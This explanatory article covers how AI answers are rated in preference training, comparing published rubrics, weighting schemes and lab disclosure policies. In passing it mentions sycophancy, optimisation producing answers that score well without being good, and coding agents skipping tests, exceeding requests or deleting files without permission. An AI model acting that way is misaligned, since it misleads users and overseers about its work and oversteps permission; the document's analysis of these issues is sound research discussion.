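# The criteria used to rate AI answers in preference training, and whether they should be disclosed

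## What are rating criteria, and where do they enter training?

Rating criteria are the qualities that people, and increasingly other AI models, use to judge a chatbot's answers during training. The best known are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Training converts these judgments into a number, called the reward, and makes high-reward answers more likely. The criteria therefore affect much of what users notice, such as when the chatbot refuses, how long its answers are, and whether it contradicts someone who is wrong. AI companies publish some of their criteria and keep the rest private, and how much they should disclose is an open question.

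A language model needs this stage because developers first train it to predict the next word of text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that this is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or code is right, but nobody can write such a check for advice, explanations or poems. Preference training relies instead on people's ability to compare answers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who teaches a course on the subject, observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write the better one themselves.

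### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the chatbot against the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues describe, is old but a convenient example because OpenAI published the details.

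OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The criteria have most of their effect when raters compare answers. Each rater has read written instructions, applies them (more or less) to the answers, and ranks them from best to worst. The InstructGPT raters also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice, but OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings.

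A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. What ties that number to the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(reward of A - reward of B))
```

Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives about a 69% chance that the rater chooses A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give about 69%.

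Training the reward model reverses this calculation, working from the raters' known choices back to the unknown rewards. The training procedure adjusts the model until its rewards make those choices probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.37 if the rater picked A and about 1.17 if the rater picked B, which leads to a larger correction.

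The formula doesn't record why the rater chose A, and it usually leaves out how strongly they preferred it. In some early work, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but researchers reduced the marks to a simple choice between the two answers for training, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF. Helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the rater's own taste all end up in the same number. Reward models also imitate raters imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, they predicted the preferences of the raters who had supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70%.

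In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards those that scored well. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the chatbot drifted from its starting point, because a model optimised too hard against an imperfect score starts to produce answers that score well without being good. The prompts at this stage had no human ratings, so the raters' criteria reached the chatbot only through the reward model's approximation of them.

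OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that the procedure aligned the models to the preferences of the raters and of the researchers who guided them through written instructions, feedback on examples and informal conversation. Of these forms of guidance, a company could most easily publish the written instructions.

### When a model does the grading

Human comparisons are slow and expensive. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at around $500,000 and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches. Developers therefore have an incentive to let a model do some of the judging. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written principles for this purpose to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model gives feedback on answers using a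 fixed list of principles.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of rubric-based training that researchers at Scale AI, a data company, applied to medical and scientific questions. A language model first uses a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. It labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid), and the label determines the criterion's weight. The chatbot in training then writes 16 answers, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer. An answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

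The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that fails only the Optional criterion then scores 2.6 / 2.9, or about 0.90, while one that fails only the Essential criterion scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a variant without the arithmetic, in which the judge received the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and returned one overall grade from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall. It has no numerical weights to disclose, because the weighing happens inside the judge.

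The approach has moved beyond research prototypes. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to check automatically, and needed only a small set of human annotations. The network being trained also graded the answers, and it learned to answer and to grade together.

Companies still use human raters, though. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, which is a gap in what companies disclose.

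In classic RLHF, a rubric guides human raters, whose choices later train a reward model. In rubric-based training, the judge uses the rubric's text directly to score each answer, so editing one line can change the reward on the next answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists easier auditing of rewards as an advantage of explicit criteria, though only people who have the rubric can use it for this.

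### Policy, guidelines, criteria and weights

Talk of "the rules" a chatbot is trained on tends to run together four different things.

A behaviour policy is a company's public statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company describes as its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

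Rater guidelines are the instructions for the people who grade the answers. Lambert describes them as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the AI company and its data vendor agree on after signing a contract. People outside the lab normally don't see them.

Some criteria apply to only one prompt, like those in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the user when to call an ambulance. A company could have many thousands of these, most of them written by a model.

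Finally there are the weights, which settle how much each score counts when the scores point in different directions.

Only the reward acts directly on the chatbot. In rubric-based training, the prompt's criteria and their weights are terms in the formula for the reward, so they affect it directly. Rater guidelines affect it less directly, by shaping the judgments that a reward model learns to imitate. A behaviour policy is usually further removed still, because it influences the staff who write the guidelines and rubrics, and they may follow it closely or loosely. Because commercial RLHF is closed, outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received, which Lambert calls an unaudited gap.

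An important exception is when a company gives the text of its policy to a model judge, which then grades answers against it, as happened with the list of principles in Constitutional AI. Shan and Shao even treat constitutions and rubrics as the same mathematical object at different levels of generality. A constitution describes what the evaluator cares about before seeing the prompt, and a rubric describes what that means for a particular prompt. This seems mathematically right, and it means that readers of a published policy can't tell from the text alone how the company uses it. The company might grade answers directly against the policy, or the policy might be a statement of intent three steps removed from any grade.

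Weights get the least public attention of the four and probably deserve more. In a May 2025 post about an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI explained that it trains with several reward signals at once, and that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behavior.

### One pair of answers, different weights

Suppose a user asks for something slightly risky. Answer A is detailed and useful but careless about the risk, so it scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Answer B is cautious but gives little detail, so it scores 2 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. Each answer's reward is the weighted sum of its two scores.

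| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Reward of A | Reward of B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | tie |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 | B |

Both criteria and the scores are the same in every row. Someone who knows the criteria and each answer's scores still cannot tell which answer training will favour without knowing the weights.

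InstructGPT's raters were given priorities among the criteria but no numerical weights, so they weighed the criteria in their heads. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The excerpts printed in the paper come from the evaluation instructions, so a reader who took them for the training instructions would get the order of priorities backwards.

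Commercial and research systems often balance more than two terms. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on agents that write research reports, combines the rubric score with separate rewards for format, citation quality and use of search tools, and gives the rubric score the largest weight.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's effect on the reward is its weight multiplied by its "gain", the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion and its average score for answers that don't. In the example of answers A and B, suppose the weights are 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, and the judge again scores A 4 and B 2 for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the judge separates them less, giving the riskier A 3 and the safer B 3.5. A then earns 3.3 and B earns 3.05, so the riskier answer wins even though harmlessness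 has more than twice the weight.

Fan and colleagues found that gains do vary this much in practice. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the average gain was about 22 points on the judge's raw scale, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. On one dataset, rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain reduced the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a weak signal also stretches the noise in it. To work out what a rubric actually rewards, an outsider would therefore want the rubric, the judge, and a set of answers whose correct grades are already known.

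## What do the published rubrics ask raters to judge?

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind each published a rubric, or large parts of one, in a research paper. The models in those papers are obsolete, but later rubrics still use the papers' vocabulary. All four companies wanted answers that were useful, true and safe, but they differed on what those words meant, how raters should record their judgments, and what to do when the more useful answer was less safe.

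The phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless" comes from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, chose the three words because they are simple and memorable, and added brief notes on each:

- **Helpful:** the assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as possible, and asks for details it needs. Ideally it also redirects ill-informed requests, such as a plan to build a website in assembly language.
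- **Honest:** the assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities and, as far as it can be, about its internal state.
- **Harmless:** the assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

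The notes contain no scale and no order of priority. Askell and colleagues expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and wrote that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. Their definition of "helpful" already includes part of that compromise. The assistant should attempt a task only "as long as this isn't harmful", so refusing to explain how to build a bomb doesn't make it less helpful.

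### Making the criteria checkable

Honesty was the hardest of the three criteria for raters to judge, because it requires comparing what a model states with what it believes, and nobody can tell what a model believes from its answers. Ouyang and colleagues gave this as their reason for measuring truthfulness instead, meaning whether an answer's statements are true. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, uses "correct" in place of "honest" because its methods did not address honesty directly.

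*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a dialogue model of the same name, uses a third substitute, "groundedness". This is the share of answers making claims about the outside world that can be backed by an authoritative source. If three raters all knew a claim to be true, Google treated it as common knowledge. Otherwise, the raters wrote down the searches they would run to check it. Claims that the model made in character, such as having baked three cakes last week, needed no source. Sparrow's raters had more help, because when the chatbot searched the web, they saw the passage it had found. They then judged separately whether the answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it.

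These substitutes cover false statements but omit the most demanding part of the 2021 definition, honesty about the model's internal state. They keep more of the requirement to be honest about abilities. Sparrow's rules, for example, forbid it to pretend to have a body or to claim that it has sent an email.

OpenAI at first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but replaced this with narrower questions because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. Raters gave each answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and then answered 11 yes/no questions. Some concerned usefulness, such as whether the answer attempted the wrong task, satisfied a constraint in the instruction or invented facts. Others covered sexual content, violent content, harmful advice, denigration of a protected group, and encouragement of violence or self-harm. Two were about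 whether the answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment, which is not necessarily a fault.

Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind split their goals more finely, into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. One is "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another forbids financial advice but allows general questions about investment. They drew the harm rules from existing literature on harmful language, consulted an in-house lawyer about medical, legal and financial advice, and based most of the helpfulness rules on common failures of an earlier version of the chatbot. They warned that the list was not comprehensive and would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

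In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by contrast, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Although Anthropic left two words undefined, it settled much of the behaviour in a page of expanded instructions and worked examples that raters working on helpfulness could open. In one example, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost, and the assistant replies that the price is $317 on October 8th. The instructions call this a terrible response that raters should never reward, since the assistant has no access to prices. The preferred answer admits the limitation, recommends a search engine and guesses at a few hundred dollars.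 In another example, the assistant passes on advice about cats and dogs from its "son Cody", which the instructions label misleading and dishonest. On the same page, Anthropic asks raters to fact-check specific claims, although the main text of the paper says that the researchers did not expect much fact-checking.

### Scales and votes

Google's raters marked LaMDA's answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" on three aspects of quality. A sensible answer fits the conversation and doesn't contradict what came before. A trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness, so Google also asked whether the answer was specific. If a user says they love Eurovision, "Me too" is sensible but would fit almost any conversation, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is specific. Finally, raters judged whether the answer was interesting, for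 instance because it was witty, unexpected or insightful.

Five raters judged each answer, and an answer counted as having a quality if at least three marked "yes". An answer that was not sensible automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting. For safety, Google had three raters check each answer against a list of objectives, and the answer passed only if, for each objective, at least two raters found no violation. Majority votes are simple, but they discard information, because an answer that two of five raters found interesting gets the same label as one that none of them did.

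DeepMind's rule ratings lost information in a similar way. A rater saw one rule, tried to lead Sparrow into breaking it, and then chose between "definitely break", "probably break", "unsure", "probably follow" and "definitely follow". For training, DeepMind merged the two "break" options and the two "follow" options and discarded the "unsure" ratings, so the reward model was not trained on the cases that raters found hardest to judge.

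Graded scales keep more detail if each grade is clearly described. *HelpSteer* (2023), an open dataset from the chip company Nvidia, has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 200 raters in the United States worked from guidelines that defined every level of every attribute. *HelpSteer2* (2024) prints a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, a 4 is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", a 2 is partially helpful but misses the overall goal, and a 0 misses the essence of the request.

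Nvidia's correctness scale penalizes making something up more than leaving something out, which users are unlikely to guess from the word "correctness". An answer can lack a small amount of information and still earn a 3, but a 3 must contain no misleading information or hallucinations (invented facts). An answer with even a minor invention belongs at level 2.

Some evidence suggests that separate scores are worth the effort. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a dataset in which a model rated answers both overall and on separate aspects. When the researchers mixed this dataset with other open data to train reward models, the overall scores added 3.1% to the average improvement in accuracy and the separate scores added 4.2%. The gap is small but in the expected direction.

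### When criteria conflict

OpenAI printed the most explicit rule for conflicts. In its instructions for the final evaluations, a more truthful and harmless answer normally beats a more helpful one. The helpful answer wins only if three conditions all hold:

1. It is much more helpful than the other answer.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task is not in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

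When one answer is far more useful than another but gets a small detail wrong, a rater should prefer the useful answer if the user wanted ideas for a birthday party, but the accurate one if the user wanted help with a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training data because, they said, any other priority would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse. In the evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

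A second set of instructions, for judging toxic text, shows how useful seeing the exact wording can be. Raters scored how plausibly an answer continued a sentence, from 1 (not at all plausible) to 7 (excellent). A later passage, on how to weigh plausibility against toxicity, describes two answers as "both plausible" if they would score 2, which is close to the bottom of the scale. The 2 is probably left over from an earlier version of the scale, and a careful rater could have applied the passage in two quite different ways.

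Anthropic avoided the conflict by having raters judge helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks. In one, raters chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* answer. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for the first task and 44,000 for the second, so the balance between the two criteria depended partly on how much of each dataset went into training. Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful", and in a message to its most trusted raters it suggested treating factual inaccuracy as a harm. A false statement could therefore count as unhelpful in one task and harmful in the other.

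DeepMind left the conflict to arithmetic. When it trained Sparrow, the reward for an answer was roughly:

```
reward = preference score
       + average of the rule scores
       - penalties for length and bad formatting
```

The preference score comes from a reward model that DeepMind trained on raters' choices of the best answer, and each rule score is the estimated probability that Sparrow followed that rule. DeepMind rescaled both kinds of score before adding them, so that neither would dominate just because its numbers were larger. A high enough preference score could still make up for a broken rule. Glaese and colleagues also suspected that many of the raters who chose the best answers had never done the rule task, and so may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it. The length penalty is also a criterion, but raters didn't apply it, and it would not appear in their instructions.

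Averaging can hide a serious violation. Suppose Sparrow almost certainly followed 22 rules (0.99 each) and almost certainly broke one (0.01). Ignoring the rescaling, the average is about 0.95, compared with 0.99 if it had almost certainly followed all 23. DeepMind used a different formula when it had Sparrow write eight candidate answers and show the user the best. It multiplied the 23 rule scores together and took the 23rd root, which lowers the score in this example much further, to about 0.81.

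Google treated safety as a filter. LaMDA wrote several candidate answers, and the system discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. High quality could not make up for failing the filter, whereas in Sparrow's sum it could. The system ranked the remaining answers by quality, giving sensibleness three times as much weight as specificity or interestingness. Suppose one candidate scores 0.95 for sensible, 0.5 for specific and 0.2 for interesting, and another scores 0.75, 0.7 and 0.5. The first wins by 3.55 to 3.45, but with equal weights it would lose by 1.65 to 1.95. *LaMDA* acknowledges that combining all the safety objectives into one score is a weakness, because nobody can give one kind of harm more weight than another. It adds that Google wrote the objectives for a US context.

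*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the criteria apart, but sets a limit on harm during training. The paper covers models that answer questions about images, and its dataset has one preference label for helpfulness and another for safety. The method trains the model to be as helpful as possible within that limit. Somebody has to choose the limit, and that choice determines how much helpfulness the model gives up.

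| Rubric | What raters judge | Scale | If criteria conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Helpful, honest, harmless | None | An unspecified compromise |
| Ouyang and colleagues (final evaluations) | Helpful, truthful, harmless | 1 to 7 overall, 11 yes/no questions | Truthfulness and harmlessness usually win |
| Bai and colleagues | The more helpful answer, or the more harmful one | Choice between two, with strength of preference | Separate tasks, so raters never decide |
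| Glaese and colleagues | The best answer, and 23 rules | Choice of best; five levels per rule, reduced to two | The scores are added |
| *LaMDA* | Quality, safety, groundedness | Mostly yes/no/maybe, with a vote | Safety filter first, then weighted quality |
| *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness and correctness, among others | 0 to 4 for each | Separate scores, so raters never decide |
| Ji and colleagues | Helpfulness and safety | A preference on each; safety from −3 to +3 | Most helpful within a safety limit |

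### The shifting meaning of "helpful"

Nearly every rubric in the table uses the word "helpful" or "helpfulness", but the definitions differ. Askell and colleagues apply it only to harmless tasks. OpenAI's definition has no such exception, and requires an answer to follow the user's intention and help solve the task, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. Google's narrower definition in *LaMDA* requires that the user find the answer useful *and* have confirmed with a search tool that it is correct. *HelpSteer2* rates correctness on a separate scale, so an answer could in principle be rated helpful for serving the spirit of the request well and still be partly wrong.

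*Safe RLHF-V* goes furthest in separating helpfulness from safety. Ji and colleagues labelled the two independently and describe them as "orthogonal", meaning that a score on one should not depend on the other. Under Askell and colleagues' definition, an assistant gets no credit for a clear, accurate and complete answer to a request for help with a serious crime. Under a helpfulness label that disregards safety, the same answer could be the best possible one, and only the safety label would count against it.

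Their safety scale also covers something that would probably fall under helpfulness in other rubrics. It runs from −3 for the most harmful answers to +3 for the safest. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1. To get 2 or 3, an answer must give stronger advice, such as a warning and an explanation of the danger. A company that says it trains for "helpfulness and safety" therefore hasn't revealed whether a refusal loses points for helpfulness, or whether a curt refusal scores worse than a considerate one.

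### Criteria for model judges

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prints several prompts for model judges. The one for harmlessness closely follows the 2021 notes from Anthropic. The judge considers whether the answer is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without modesty or care. It replies only YES or NO, so the result doesn't show which of the three was the problem. Another prompt asks which of two answers Reddit users would be more likely to upvote, rather than which the judge itself considers better, and notes that people often upvote answers for being entertaining as well as helpful.

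Rubrics written for a single prompt can be more specific. Gunjal and colleagues recommend that each criterion make sense without outside context, much as DeepMind wanted its rules to in 2022. They also recommend basing criteria on expert knowledge and giving factual correctness more weight than style.

Recent research applies rubrics to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) lists 24 features for judging coding agents. Two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, proposed patterns that separated successful sessions from failures, and human experts then merged, split and refined them. Thirteen of the features are yes/no questions about faults, such as whether the agent misunderstood the user, skipped tests, did more than the user asked or took risky actions without permission. A developer can act on these answers more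 easily than on a low score for helpfulness. Two more features identify failures in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a network outage doesn't count against the agent. The rest cover how the user responds after the agent finishes.

In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model writes the criteria and keeps revising them. It receives reports on failed and successful runs and is prompted to propose criteria that distinguish the failures from the successes. A judge can mark each criterion satisfied, violated or not applicable. According to the prompt, a criterion "carries no information" if a judge would also mark it violated in the successful runs. Existing criteria that apply to nearly every run may be replaced.

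This makes sense as a way to predict success, but it can exclude criteria that matter for safety. If an agent deletes files without permission in every run, including the successful ones, a criterion against this would not separate success from failure, so the prompt would steer the model away from including it. Outsiders would also need more than one version of such a rubric, since the criteria can change from one round to the next. Both 2026 papers describe research systems, and leading companies may write their production rubrics quite differently.

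### What are the raters for?

Instructions also contain clues about the role a company intends for its raters. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under "extension", raters try to answer as the designers would. Under "evidence", they supply information the designers lack, about facts or about what a community believes. Under "authority", they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the wider population.

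Small differences in wording can suggest different roles for raters. Asking which answer best fits company policy suggests extension, asking whether most people would find an answer offensive suggests evidence, and asking whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all suggests authority.

The raters' role matters most when they disagree. If they stand in for the designers, a dissenting rater has made a mistake, and the company can correct the rating or stop using the rater. If they report what a community thinks, the disagreement is part of what the company wanted to learn. If they have authority as representatives, removing dissenters undermines the reason for consulting them.

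Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, which seems clearly right. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it chose raters partly by how often they agreed with those researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Coyne also points out that raters who were told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could not tell whether to apply the company's standards, their own or the community's. OpenAI's definitions of these terms and its rule for conflicts between them reduce this ambiguity. But for borderline cases, it advised raters to choose the answer they would rather receive, which relies on their own taste in a process meant to reproduce the researchers' judgment.

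Coyne puts the Anthropic and DeepMind papers in the evidence category, which is more debatable. Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" and did not filter them by agreement, but it also gave them examples of answers never to reward and discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Coyne regards the Slack channel as a minor inconsistency, but the examples pass on the designers' views more directly.

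Whether an answer from Sparrow contains financial advice may be a question of fact, but DeepMind decided that the chatbot should not give any. Coyne makes a similar distinction for Constitutional AI, where the designers choose the principles and a model supplies evidence about how they apply, and his description fits Sparrow too. DeepMind also used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. The researchers set the answers to those checks, and Coyne treats tests against designers' answers as a sign of extension.

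These distinctions affect who is responsible for the result. A company could say that independent experts or representative members of the public had shaped its model, while keeping control by choosing the raters and examples and retaining the power to overrule. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". Publishing the instructions would help outsiders notice it, but outsiders would also need to know how the company selected its raters and combined their answers.

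Coyne proposes using different raters for different questions. Designers could settle matters of tone, people with relevant knowledge could check facts such as medication doses, and a sample of the community could report what it finds offensive. A representative group could decide how a chatbot handles political controversies. This proposal does not settle who should decide how to weight the scores when they conflict, and Coyne argues that the same three options apply to that decision. For the OpenAI, Google and DeepMind rubrics, the designers made that decision themselves.

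## What do the leading labs disclose about grading today?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long behaviour policies for their current models and describe in general terms how they use these policies in training. Neither policy contains rater guidelines, training criteria for individual prompts, or the weights used to combine several scores into one reward. The public knows more about how InstructGPT's raters worked in 2022 than about how OpenAI grades answers now. For Google, Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers, the broadest evidence is an independent transparency index from December 2025.

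### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released a first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it said that it intended the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on RLHF, and that it would explore how far models could learn from the text directly. This nearly describes the Spec as a document for raters, but OpenAI was stating a plan, and its later account is less specific.

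In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it trains its models to follow the Spec and evaluates them against it, but called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec is meant mainly for people, including OpenAI's own staff, rather than for the model. OpenAI named one training technique, deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of a policy and reasons about it before answering. It said that different kinds of behaviour often need different techniques, but did not say which techniques it uses for which parts of the Spec.

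The Spec's core is a ranking of instructions by their source. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation. Developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, outrank users. Even hints from context can override guidelines. For example, if a user asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

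In that version, OpenAI also acknowledged that the public text "may not include every detail", but described it as fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. In the March 2026 post, OpenAI explained that much of the Spec summarises broader internal work on behaviour, safety and policy, and that writing it largely involves making that work simpler and more accessible. More detailed material evidently exists, and some of it presumably reaches the people who write rubrics.

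On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them as follows:

- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI calls this the foundation, and it now includes the rules on whose instructions take priority.
- **Harm minimisation:** respecting firm safety limits and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of actions.
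- **Honesty and transparency:** being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- **Human agency:** strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- **Care:** attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. It is also exploring new training methods to teach the values, and has promised to share results.

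Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He notes that few people would object to any of the five values, but that the values often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This matters for grading because worked examples are the part of a policy most like a rubric. In March, OpenAI had said its examples often involve a hard prompt "near an important decision boundary". If Mowshowitz is right, many of the new ones would give a rater or model judge little help with close calls.

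The October update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The February 2025 version had a section called "Use appropriate style", which OpenAI described as default guidance on formatting and delivery. Style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. This could mean that OpenAI no longer grades style against fixed standards, or only that it keeps those standards somewhere else. Either way, readers of the public text now have fewer clues about which tone, length and format earn a high reward. Mowshowitz objects that some of the cuts were not about style, since they included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious.

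At least one part of the Spec concerns the reward directly. According to the March post, under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. This is an unusually concrete promise about training, but outsiders would need to see the reward signals to check it.

### Anthropic's constitution

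Anthropic described its first constitution, from 2023, as a set of principles for Constitutional AI. The current one, published in January 2026, explains at length the values the company wants its model Claude to have and the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action.

Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays "a crucial role" in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Claude is its primary audience, whereas OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people. The constitution is the final authority on what Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. It applies to mainline, generally available Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

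Anthropic has been more specific than OpenAI about how the text is used in training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to create training data. This data includes conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers in line with its values, and "rankings of possible responses".

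When Claude ranks answers according to the constitution, it does the job of a human rater, so the constitution seems to be used directly in grading some of the data. Anthropic's description omits how much of its preference data comes from this process, which passages the ranking model sees, and what other graders contribute. Two companies could give the same constitution to different graders and get different rankings.

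InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude also follows more specific instructions from Anthropic in sensitive areas such as medical advice and cybersecurity, provided they don't conflict with the constitution. Many of the hard cases in grading come from these areas, such as deciding how much detail to give about a drug dose or a software vulnerability.

The law professor Yuval Shany treats Claude's constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A standard such as "drive with care" gives a police officer more discretion than a rule such as a speed limit. In training, the judge model and the staff who choose and instruct it have that discretion.

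Critics writing in Lawfare argue that Anthropic's framing overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape Claude's behaviour lies. The second criticism is fair in the case of grading. Anthropic has published its principles in full, but it decides internally who or what applies them and how much the results count.

### Why a behaviour policy is not a rubric

A behaviour policy states how a model should behave, but it can leave open much of what a rubric specifies about how answers are scored. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer notes that the industry is heavily regulated and sets out a plan. The violating answer insists on addressing the ethics of the business before offering one.

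Suppose two companies adopt this example as policy and write rubrics for it. Both award up to 10 points for the quality of the plan, but one deducts 2 points for moralising and the other deducts 6.

| Answer | Points for the plan | Score under the first rubric | Score under the second rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan with a moralising introduction | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Thin plan without one | 6 | 6 | 6 |

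In training, the first rubric favours the full plan and the second favours the thin one. Both rubrics follow the policy, since both penalise moralising, so someone who had read only the policy could not predict which answer would win.

The Spec contains what OpenAI calls "decision rubrics", which list considerations but assign no points to them. Under the rubric on side effects, for example, an agent should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises and prefer reversible approaches, while balancing these against finishing the task quickly and well. A judge comparing a fast agent that overwrote a file with a slow one that made a backup would still have to decide how much weight to give the delay.

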